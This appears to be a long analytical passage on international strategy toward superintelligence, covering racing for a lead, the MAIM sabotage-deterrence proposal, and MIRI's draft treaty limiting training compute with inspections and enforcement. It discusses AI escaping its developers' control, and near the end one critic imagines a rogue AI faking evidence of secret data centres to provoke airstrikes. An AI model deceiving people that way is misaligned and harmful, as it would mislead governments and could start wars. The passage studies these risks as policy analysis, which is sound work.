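The third risk would remain even if the United States won without a fight. Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumption behind the race makes this risk worse. An AI that could defeat the world's armed forces would be extremely dangerous if it escaped control, and the sudden progress needed for a decisive lead would leave little time to develop new safety methods. They also fear for democracy in the winning country, because the few people controlling such an AI would have the same overwhelming power over their fellow citizens as over foreigners.

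### Whether restraint makes sense

Supporters of racing often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. Which game it is depends on how good it would be to race alone and win. The table gives the illustrative payoffs from the two critical papers, with higher numbers being better.

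| | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| *Against racing to AGI*, the racers' view | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| *Against racing to AGI*, after its criticisms | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. If the payoff from racing alone were 9 instead of 2, that threshold would rise to one in two, and if the payoff were above 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma again. Their optimism about cooperation therefore depends heavily on the claim that even the winner would do badly.

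Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revised numbers support restraint less than the two writers suggest. Under those numbers, racing is no worse than holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races, so a country should still race unless it is certain its rival will hold back. They warn readers not to put much weight on the exact figures. They rely instead on the claim that a country can influence its rival's choice, so that China becomes less likely to race if the United States holds back. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

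### How supporters of a lead can answer

Their best reply is that someone will build superintelligence anyway. Katzke and Futerman show the force of this reply with an example in which American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of their own superintelligence, but a 20 percent chance that China will build one if they don't. If the leaders consider a Chinese victory as bad as extinction, they will go ahead, even though the rest of the world shares the risk. Only confidence that China would hold back could change their minds, and Aschenbrenner thinks no treaty could provide it.

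Supporters can also dispute the first of the three ways out. Katzke and Futerman say there is no reason to race against a country that has not grasped the importance of superintelligence. Aschenbrenner, however, worries that China will grasp it later, and a government might want to build a lead before then. But China would probably realize this when it saw the United States pulling ahead, which is also when it would have the most reason to attack.

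The American nuclear arsenal might deter China from attacking data centres in the United States. This gives the American government a real advantage over a private lab. But China's own arsenal would also discourage the United States from bombing Chinese data centres.

Aschenbrenner's proposed deal is meant to remove China's reason to attack. It requires China to believe the United States' promise of non-interference, even though the United States could soon break it without fear of punishment. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think preventive war is especially plausible when the country leading the race cannot make such a promise credible. An earlier offer, made while China could still retaliate, would be easier to believe, but the United States would then have less power to dictate the terms.

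The atomic bomb is the closest historical test of the plan, and it does not favour it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949. It proposed international control of atomic energy, the Soviet Union refused, and Washington did not use its monopoly to stop the Soviet programme. The arms race that followed led to the Cuban missile crisis. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* recounts that President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war in that crisis at between one in three and even. Supporters could reply that superintelligence would be far more powerful than a few early bombs, but they would need to prove it.

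### What one state or a coalition would need

A government would not have to overcome its own police and army, but to stop China's AI projects against China's will, it would still need a strategic monopoly or a willingness to risk nuclear war. A lead of months or years does not necessarily provide that much power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that there may be no single decisive step in AI progress, so the leader might have to be fifteen steps ahead instead of one.

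Such a lead would also be hard to keep. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, where only level five would stop the most capable states. A rival that stole the leading model could catch up at once if it had the skills and computers to use it.

The United States could give a national project lawful authority at home, especially if Congress funded it and, as Aschenbrenner suggests, the Senate confirmed its leaders, but no American law would ensure that China saw it as legitimate. To restrain China, a purely national project would therefore have to rely on its lead in AI or on a deal that China accepted under pressure.

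A coalition of democracies could have a larger margin and more legitimacy than the United States alone. Its members would control most of the supply chain for advanced chips, and more countries would regard its rules as fair. Members could also stop one another, including the United States, from abusing the technology. But China would still be outside the coalition, with nuclear weapons and reasons to fear the project, so the coalition would need nearly as large a margin over China as the United States would alone. If China joined, the other members would no longer have to overpower it, but they and China would have to trust each other not to copy the work and race ahead on their own.

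## Rival states deter each other by threatening sabotage

Katzke and Futerman warn that a country falling behind in a race to superintelligence would have reason to attack the leader. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang see the same danger and want to use it as a deterrent. In March 2025 they proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), an arrangement in which every government expects its rivals to sabotage any bid for AI dominance and so has little reason to make one. Hendrycks directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran Scale AI at the time, which supplies training data to AI developers.

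Proponents of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) argue that a rival's AI project threatens everyone else's survival whether it succeeds or goes wrong. If the rival keeps control of a superintelligent system, it may be able to dominate all other countries. If it loses control, the system may endanger everybody. A promise to use superintelligence peacefully would therefore not be enough unless other governments believed both that the rival was honest and that its engineers could control the system. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to MAIM's critics, adds that the danger of losing control would alarm even the rival's allies.

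The larger the advantage a government expects its rival to gain, the harder it would fight to prevent the first outcome. New drones or very destructive cyberweapons might give the rival subnuclear dominance, while a reliable missile shield could bring it close to a strategic monopoly. A government that expected its rival to gain only subnuclear dominance could still rely on its own nuclear weapons, and might not think sabotage worth the risk. But it would have to guess which advantage its rival would gain before either existed.

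MAIM would supplement mutual assured destruction (MAD). Nuclear-armed states could also disable each other's AI projects, which would stop any of them from using AI to escape MAD.

### From spying to open attack

Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder. A worried government would begin by spying on a rival's project and might then sabotage it covertly. If that failed, it could launch overt cyberattacks, then physically strike data centres, and as a last resort threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary. Because the early steps do limited damage, the target has several chances to back down before a physical strike.

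The threat is plausible because AI projects are easy to find and hard to protect. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most labs is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Burying a data centre would add years and enormous cost, and rivals could still sabotage the site during construction or bribe someone who worked there.

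For these reasons, Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM the default. Governments can already spy on and damage each other's projects, so they only have to recognise their situation to bring MAIM about, without signing anything.

Hendrycks and colleagues predict that rival states will deter each other by threatening sabotage, and they also recommend that states preserve this standoff and make it safer. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (2025), Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), treats the prediction and the recommendation separately. Someone could expect sabotage but think it would be a disaster, or welcome a MAIM standoff but doubt that one will form.

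### Keeping both sides vulnerable

The model for preserving the standoff is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union strictly limited their defences against each other's missiles. A country that could shoot down a retaliatory strike might be tempted to attack first, so both countries were safer if they stayed vulnerable to retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues want a similar understanding that neither side will fortify its data centres. They think even a rumour of fortification could persuade a rival that a bid for dominance had begun.

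*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests several other precautions. Governments would discuss the escalation ladder in advance, so that nobody mistook an attack on a training run for the start of a general war. They would build large data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, so that a strike would kill fewer people. Inspections would help them distinguish data centres used to pursue superintelligence from those that only serve customers. Governments would also keep AI chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes, which may not respond to threats as a cautious government would.

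One weakness of the comparison with the ABM Treaty is that satellites can see missile-defence sites but not better cybersecurity, which AI companies have good reasons to want. Under MAIM, a lab would somehow have to keep out criminals and terrorists but not a rival power's intelligence services. Delaney concludes that people who favour MAIM should not want labs to reach level five, the top of the cybersecurity scale. The treaty also lasted only as long as both sides wanted it to. The United States withdrew in 2002 because it wanted missile defences.

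*AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the field of AI security, instead calls for a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage of American AI systems. The United States would commit to specific responses, such as sanctions, if anyone stole a model or attacked AI infrastructure. By following this advice, the government would be trying to end the vulnerability that MAIM depends on.

### Where the red line would be

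Under MAD, governments know what would trigger retaliation, because a nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else. Wildeford and Delaney (2025) argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that AI development has no equally clear trigger. If the United States moved toward superintelligence in small steps, a tactic strategists call salami slicing, China might never find a step that clearly justified an attack.

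David Abecassis develops the objection in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). His checklist, drawn from the general theory of deterrence, starts with three conditions about the red line: the unwanted action must require crossing it, the other side must be able to see when someone crosses it, and both sides must know where it is. AI progress fits these conditions badly. A model that is better at programming will probably be better at AI research too, even if its developers didn't intend that. A foreign government also has to judge a model's abilities from a distance, when the developers themselves cannot predict exactly what a new model will be able to do and can add to its abilities after training.

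Abecassis also argues that the plan is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give governments leverage to demand inspections, but a government needs something like inspections to know when to carry out the threat. To get around this problem, it might have to threaten targets unconnected with dangerous AI, and other countries would resist that as blackmail.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that they have named a red line, which they call an intelligence recursion. In it, a huge fleet of AIs would design the next generation of AI with full autonomy. Abecassis worries that this stage could pass too quickly for anyone to respond, but Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would last months or years in most projections. They also deny that deterrence needs exact lines. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear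 weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has used a cyberattack to take down the US power grid. Delaney similarly argues that nobody knows exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that no NATO country ever would.

These examples show that a vague threat can work, but they involve events that people notice at once, such as a power cut across a continent. A lab hands its research over to AI task by task, and Rendall and colleagues think the early stages are arguably visible already, because AI coding agents have become crucial to AI engineering. A rival would have to tell from outside whether machines were doing most of the research or all of it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this kind of observation is harder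 than MAIM's proponents allow.

### Whether sabotage would stop a determined rival

Deterrence can work by denial, which convinces an opponent that an action will fail, or by punishment, which makes the opponent worse off even if the action succeeds. MAIM relies mainly on denial, and Abecassis doubts that sabotage can achieve it. Developers watch training closely and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In AI war games that Abecassis took part in, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects. The attacks slowed both sides, but he had not yet seen them stop either one. He admits that this is a small sample.

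If denial fails, a government must resort to punishment, such as attacks on targets outside the AI industry. Abecassis thinks that would make MAIM far more dangerous, because threats of punishment are more likely to start an uncontrolled escalation.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND pointed out another difficulty, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote in their reply. A country loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged. Since giving it up makes the loss certain, while carrying on leads to a loss only if the sabotage works, the threat by itself gives the country little reason to stop.

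Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop superintelligence. A country that kept pursuing superintelligence would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. It might also choose safer methods if its rivals reserved their worst threats for an intelligence recursion. If it ignored demands for talks and several rounds of escalation, its rivals would know that its intentions were hostile and could "justifiably consider sober next steps".

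The reply shows that sabotage could make a race slower and more expensive. But if a country has already withstood cyberattacks, the "next steps" would have to be larger attacks, so deterrence would depend on punishment instead of denial, as Abecassis feared. A better answer is that a country may gain something by giving up its project, because if its rivals stop too, it no longer has to fear their superintelligence. But this is an incentive only if the country can check that they have stopped.

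Delaney gives two reasons to expect more from sabotage. The computing power for frontier AI is still concentrated in a few places, and defending it would take time that a rival could use to catch up. A rival could also tamper with an AI system, or claim to have done so, and leave its owners afraid to use it for military purposes. One of MAIM's defenders, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, counts theft as a kind of sabotage because a stolen model narrows the gap between the two countries.

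### Whether the standoff would be stable

Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. The Cold War never became a direct war because neither side could gain from striking first, whereas MAIM would keep both sides constantly ready to do so. Each would study the other's AI research with near paranoia and could easily misread what it saw. He and his two RAND colleagues had earlier called the likely result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He adds that a country that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could then block the attack, so each side would feel pressure to hurry.

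*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts the contrast with MAD into mathematical form. Suppose a country is considering a nuclear first strike. Let V be what it gains if the strike disarms the enemy, π the probability that this happens, D the damage it suffers if the enemy retaliates, and I the cost of the attempt. If the country does nothing, it survives and gains nothing. The strike is therefore worthwhile only if πV − (1 − π)D − I is greater than zero, which means that V must exceed

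V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

If D is 100 and I is 1, a strike with a 90 percent chance of success is worthwhile for any prize above about 12, but with a 10 percent chance the prize has to be above 910. Submarines that an attacker cannot find keep the chance of success (π) low, which lets both sides wait.

In the model's race to AGI, waiting is not safe, because a leader that succeeds dominates the loser completely and the loser has no second strike. If the leader's AGI turns out to be misaligned, both are ruined. MAIM can be understood as an attempt to make waiting safe again by making the leader's project likely to fail, which depends on how well sabotage works. The model also assumes that AGI would let the leader defeat a nuclear-armed loser, which is the most disputed point in the debate. If nuclear weapons still protected the loser, waiting would be less dangerous and sabotage less necessary.

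Hendrycks and Khoja regard such comparisons with MAD as mostly unhelpful. They say they used the parallel for teaching and that their argument rests on features of AI. Under MAD, each side must know who attacked it so that it can retaliate. MAIM relies on preemptive sabotage, and a government may hesitate to start a project that someone will probably wreck, whether or not it could prove who did it. Their closest analogy is the American effort to stop Iran from building nuclear weapons. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so that case shows little about how the United States and China would treat each other.

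The paper's point about attribution also conflicts with its claim that, if talks fail, the first small acts of sabotage can themselves warn a rival that it has crossed a line. A country that cannot tell sabotage from a software fault, or does not know who was responsible, will not get the warning. It is hard to see how these acts could be deniable and also serve as warnings.

### The risk of nuclear escalation

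Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders thinking of sabotaging an American AI project would have to consider that risk, which would be greater still if they launched a missile strike on a data centre. They might decide to risk American domination later rather than nuclear war now. The threat of sabotage could then fail to restrain the United States.

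Hendrycks and Khoja cite almost the same American threat as evidence that vague red lines work. But if fear of a nuclear response has kept China from attacking the American power grid, the same fear might keep it from openly attacking American data centres, which would weaken their case that states can deter each other by threatening sabotage.

MAIM's proponents mainly reply that critics blame it for dangers that come from the race to superintelligence itself. In any such race, governments might attack too early or on bad intelligence. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. An agreed escalation ladder, remote data centres and regular talks should make these outcomes less likely than if each government improvised.

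This is a good reply to anyone who already expects governments to fight over superintelligence, but a weaker one to someone who thinks they wouldn't fight without MAIM. MAIM requires military leaders to see certain kinds of AI research as a threat to national survival, and Delaney lists raising China's concern about a race as one thing its supporters might do. If supporters frightened governments without getting them to agree on an escalation ladder, they would make war more likely.

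The upper end of the ladder is also a problem because it may require nuclear weapons, as Mazarr argues. The most severe actions on Delaney's list of what China might do are nuclear. If the milder steps only delay a determined rival, a government near the top would have to choose between accepting the rival's superintelligence and starting a nuclear war.

### How likely the United States is to back down

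Delaney has tried to put numbers on the prediction that sabotage, or the threat of it, will keep one country from building superintelligence alone. He assumes that the United States is ahead and that China is the country considering sabotage, and he divides the argument into three premises:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. He gives this about 70 percent.
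2. If so, China takes action that delays American AI development by at least six months. He gives this about 60 percent.
3. If both hold, the United States backs down and does not risk a world war. He gives this about 60 percent as well.

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 percent. He gives reasons for and against each one. China watches American AI closely, but many influential people there doubt that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence. China would not trust the United States with overwhelming power, but it might hope to keep up by copying or stealing American models. American voters care far more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China, but politicians might fear looking weak.

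The estimates are one researcher's judgement, and the result is sensitive to them. Adding ten percentage points to each would raise it to 39 percent, and subtracting ten from each would lower it to 15 percent. Delaney's figures give a 60 percent chance that the United States backs down if Chinese sabotage causes a long delay. They also imply, though he does not calculate it, about a 17 percent chance that the first two premises hold and the third fails, meaning that China seriously damages American AI projects and the United States refuses to stop. Nuclear escalation is most likely in that case.

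Delaney does not settle whether a MAIM standoff is desirable. That depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much a slowdown would help researchers solve alignment, and how one feels about a future that the United States shares with China. People who prefer MAIM would leave data centres exposed and keep them away from cities, while people who prefer an American lead would harden them and threaten severe retaliation. Both groups could support research on alignment and verification.

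### What the threat requires

To take part in MAIM, a country only needs to be able to damage the leading country's AI project, which it may be able to do without advanced AI of its own. Delaney thinks Russia might have more reason than China to use sabotage, because it has little prospect of competing in any other way. But Russia has few AI projects to sabotage in return, so other countries would have to restrain it by other means, and the standoff would not really be mutual.

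In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer deterrence to racing because each side slows the other down instead of speeding itself up. MAIM, however, requires AI projects to stay vulnerable to sabotage, rather than requiring one state to hold a lead. Wildeford and Delaney expect that developers might spread training across many sites or move it to protected ones. If AI projects were no longer vulnerable to MAIM's mildest forms of attack, the standoff would rest on missiles alone.

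Governments would also have to believe that superintelligence is possible, that a rival's version would endanger them, and that other governments believe this too and are prepared to act. Hendrycks and Khoja say that many American security analysts already understand the stakes, and they assume that Chinese analysts do as well. Mazarr saw little sign of these beliefs in early 2026. American officials believed they were ahead and would stay there, and most reports suggested that Chinese experts expected a gradual contest in which widespread use of AI mattered as much as the best model. Views have shifted somewhat since. Gunitsky (2026) reports in *We're all going to die?* that in September China's state security minister described American AI as a serious risk to Chinese infrastructure, though that falls far short of believing that an American lab could end China's independence.

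RAND researchers published two alternatives in 2026 that would not rely on mutual vulnerability. Under Mazarr's "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would keep pace with the other's progress, monitor it closely, and disperse and harden its own AI infrastructure so that no attacker could expect a first strike to succeed. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour resilience, along with new defences against AI-enabled weapons. Mazarr and Mueller had both worked on RAND's original critique of MAIM.

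The choice between these plans and MAIM depends largely on how superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects it to come through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single moment would let one country disarm another. If he is right, well-protected data centres should calm both sides, but if superintelligence came suddenly, a rival would find a fortified data centre far more frightening than an exposed one. The RAND plans also do less for people whose main fear is losing control of AI. Frelinger and Mueller say their strategy is not meant to slow progress, and a country that cannot disrupt its rival's project could not stop it if it were run recklessly.

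### Self-defence or coercion

Rehman and his colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the coercive act is the attempt to gain total dominance, which other countries could regard as an act of war, and that sabotage is proportionate self-defence. They accept that most people do not yet think of building superintelligence this way. But they expect opinion to change as the dangers become clearer, and note that mutual assured destruction would also have sounded absurd in 1930.

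Wildeford and Delaney observe that the world currently treats training an AI system as normal and firing missiles at a data centre as an outrage. A state can most convincingly claim that sabotage is self-defence when a project might escape its developers' control, because the danger would then fall on people who never agreed to it. The claim is less convincing when a company is building a better commercial product and a foreign government merely suspects that the product could one day become a weapon. Whether international law would allow sabotage in either case is a separate question.

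A government that sabotaged other countries' AI projects while continuing its own would have almost no claim to legitimacy. Its claim would be stronger if it announced its red line in advance and didn't cross the line itself. Delaney thinks that if China were frightened enough to attack American projects, it would probably accept limits on its own AI, and that offering to do so would make the United States more willing to negotiate. Without such an offer, sabotage would look like an attempt to win the race.

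Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM would hold for some years, until governments could replace spying and sabotage with formal verification. They think wary rivals would never accept a voluntary halt unless someone could detect and disrupt violations. Abecassis would move the red line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or the assembly of enough compute to train frontier models. Governments could monitor those activities far more easily than the progress of AI research, but they would have to give up or at least delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

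## States agree to stop and let each other check

Governments could also agree not to cross a red line like the one Abecassis suggests. He and three colleagues at MIRI drafted such an agreement in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that the United States and China halt AI development well short of superintelligence, persuade other countries to join, and check that everyone complies. Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last for decades.

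A government that limits its own AI projects under a rule it has accepted has not been attacked, which removes the main reason for nuclear retaliation. Nobody needs to build an AI powerful enough to disable its data centres or disarm its missiles. Its rivals have to stop too, so it has less reason to start a preventive war out of fear of their superintelligence.

The essay *Please Don't Win the AI Race* bases its case for a global moratorium on this last point. Scher and colleagues worry mainly about misaligned AI, but they mention wars and first strikes among the other dangers a halt would reduce, hoping to persuade people who do not fear misalignment.

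A halt by one or two countries would not last. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

### Limits on computing power

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They instead limit the amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of training. They measure hardware in Nvidia H100 chips.

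| Activity | Rule in the draft agreement |
|---|---|
| Training a model with less than 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors must approve and may monitor it |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Keeping more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, together | Only at a declared and monitored site |

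Developers passed the upper limit long ago. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used about three times that much computation. MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* of the agreement cites an estimate that by 2025 about 30 models had used more than ten times the limit. The draft would not take these models out of use. Many people already have copies of the openly released ones, so the 10²³ limit is meant to stop anyone from improving them much.

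To train a medium-sized model, a developer would have to show officials its code and data and use only techniques from an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the training in writing, so either country could block it in any member state. Officials could make exceptions for safe uses such as medical technology, even for models above the upper limit.

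Each government would have 120 days to find every cluster of more than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and bring it into a declared facility. The government would submit a register of these chips, update it at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Inspectors, cameras and power measurements would show what the chips were doing, and operators would have to switch off any chips whose use nobody could verify.

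Chip factories would also have to accept monitoring or stop making AI chips. Most of these chips come from Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but still lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI.

The 16-chip limit follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s could perform 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴, so training a banned model from scratch on a small hidden cluster would be slow. But the same cluster would exceed the limit on improving an existing model in about ten weeks, which would make that limit much harder to enforce.

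### Limits on research, and inspections

Limits on computing would gradually become less effective if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two thirds each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run of 10²² FLOP would produce a model as capable as a run of 10²⁴ FLOP produces now. Governments would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually home computers.

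The draft therefore restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on training across many scattered sites, and on making AI chips more efficient. Research on narrow applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Every member would need a domestic agency to punish violations. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and might place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. They admit a few people trying a completely different approach on ordinary computers would be harder to find.

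Any member could request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The host country would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in and would have to accept up to 20 visits a year. Members would also promise not to obstruct each other's spy satellites, and would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. The United States and China would each run their own verification effort, with access to everything the inspectors found.

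### Who would run the agreement

An Executive Council, made up at first of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. It would appoint the head of a Coalition Technical Body, which would coordinate monitoring and propose adjustments to the limits as technology changed. In an emergency, the head could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it. Amendments would also need both countries' consent. All members would meet every three years to review how the agreement was working.

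A challenge inspection would need the council's consensus too, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. The other country would still have spies and satellites and would probably take a veto as a sign of guilt, but it would have to decide how to respond without seeing inside the site.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version, avoided this problem. It accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, and provided for a council of 15 countries that could approve an inspection by majority vote. Five seats were for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, which are Russia, Britain, France and the two AI leaders. The later draft may appeal more to the United States and China because nobody could outvote them, but it offers less to the other nuclear-armed countries.

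A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or destroy its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it later tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could still use force against it.

### Force as a last resort

Article XII of the draft would let a member take "Protective Actions" if it had credible evidence that any country, inside or outside the agreement, was breaking the rules to build superintelligence. Except in emergencies, the member would first have to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that, it could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb AI facilities.

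The force would have to be proportionate and end when the threat ended, and the attacker could not use it to take territory or overthrow a government. The attacker would have to state publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop. The attacker would not need the council's permission, but the council would review the attack afterwards. Scher and colleagues base all this on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter. Other governments could dispute that reading.

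Similar agreements often leave the threat of force unspoken. Scher and colleagues explain in their notes on the article that their draft is open about it because they consider deterrence "core to the effectiveness of the agreement" and think clear warnings make it work better. They also want chips kept in a few declared places, partly because members could disable them more easily there. The agreement resembles MAIM in relying on the threat of force, but its red line is a number that inspectors can check, and the countries enforcing it would have stopped their own projects.

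Under Article XII, members also promise not to treat a justified Protective Action as aggression and not to retaliate. A country outside the agreement would not have made this promise, and a member caught building superintelligence in secret would already have broken the agreement. If either had nuclear weapons, the argument against acting alone would also apply to the coalition.

The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite leave open what would happen next. The Stuxnet worm, the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran in 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998 were all aimed at countries without nuclear weapons. Their one example of a nuclear-armed target is North Korea, where they concede that Security Council sanctions did not stop the weapons programme. A footnote in both drafts compares the danger of a non-member's superintelligence to that of "a mass thermonuclear exchange". This suggests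 that preventing such a superintelligence would be worth some risk of nuclear war, but the notes on Article XII never discuss a target that could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

MIRI presents the agreement as a way to avoid war. Even without an agreement, governments that understood the danger might attack foreign AI projects, and the agreement would give them inspections and a dispute process to try first. As with MAIM, this is a good argument only if governments would otherwise fight. A legal procedure for attacking might make some governments more willing to attack.

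### The dispute over Yudkowsky's article

In an essay for TIME on 29 March 2023, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He was responding to an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which he thought was far too little. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of AI chips, he wrote, others should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that allied nuclear powers should say openly that they would run some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

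Vice headlined its report *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, and some readers thought Yudkowsky had proposed nuclear strikes on data centres. Two days after the essay appeared, he replied that he had meant conventional strikes, and that the nuclear risk came from how the target might respond. He still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first.

Yudkowsky gave a hypothetical example in which Britain, the United States and China believed that a large Russian chip cluster might kill everyone on Earth. He argued that they would destroy it even if they were certain that Russia would retaliate with nuclear weapons. He said they should therefore make this clear well in advance, because the worst outcome would be for Russia to build the cluster thinking they were bluffing. He blamed both world wars on a lack of clarity about what would make countries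 fight.

Yudkowsky is right that his essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, does not propose using nuclear weapons. Other critics understood this and still objected, because bombing a data centre in Russia or China would be an act of war regardless of who first used nuclear weapons. In an online discussion of the essay, one commenter saw its call for strikes even on nuclear powers as a reason to reject naive utilitarianism, which can seem to justify almost anything if the benefit is large enough.

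Another critic called the plan nuclear blackmail and imagined China ordering the United States to dismantle OpenAI within six months or face airstrikes. The United States would almost certainly refuse, because giving in would invite more demands, and it might speed up its AI research and hide its data centres. Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he was only describing how to enforce a treaty, and that treaties sometimes depend on force. A coalition that obeyed its own rule would have a much better claim to make such a threat than China does in this example, but a country that had refused to sign the treaty might not see the difference.

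Others could also use deception to trigger a threatened attack. The same critic suggested that a rogue AI could fake evidence of secret data centres, much as false claims about weapons of mass destruction preceded the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Members of the agreement could check such evidence by inspecting the site, but a non-member could refuse to let inspectors in.

Whether an attack would be worth the risk depends heavily on how likely the AI project is to cause a catastrophe. Yudkowsky considers extinction the expected result, so he would accept a high risk of nuclear war to prevent it. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction justifies a halt. Suppose a forbidden project had a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, and bombing it would certainly stop it but had a 20 percent chance of starting a nuclear war. Bombing it would make sense only to someone who thought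 extinction more than twice as bad as the war. Many people would think so, since extinction would also rule out all future generations, but they would need to be confident in both probabilities before risking hundreds of millions of lives.

Yudkowsky conceded that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them and that his plan was extraordinary. He cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent, although Iraq had no nuclear weapons. He did not expect governments to adopt the plan. But he thought a halt would be impossible if every country had to sign voluntarily, so any plan had to include a way to deal with countries that refused.

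### Objections to a halt

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a moratorium is "toothless" without verification or a threat of force, and that militaries want the abilities it would ban. MIRI's draft addresses the first objection by including both. The threat of force brings some of MAIM's nuclear risk, but in fewer situations, because members would use force only after inspections and other pressure had failed.

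The point about militaries is harder to answer. The draft would allow more automated monitoring and fewer foreign inspectors at sites that matter for national security. Generals might not accept the agreement without this concession, but with it a cheating government would know where to hide a project. Scher and colleagues reply that leaders who understood the danger would not want anyone to build superintelligence, including their own armed forces. They admit that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree.

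They therefore suggest starting with smaller steps. The two countries could promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and begin tracking their own chips. Next they could set up hotlines and notify each other of large training runs, and only later negotiate limits. Governments could take the early steps without believing that superintelligence would kill everyone.

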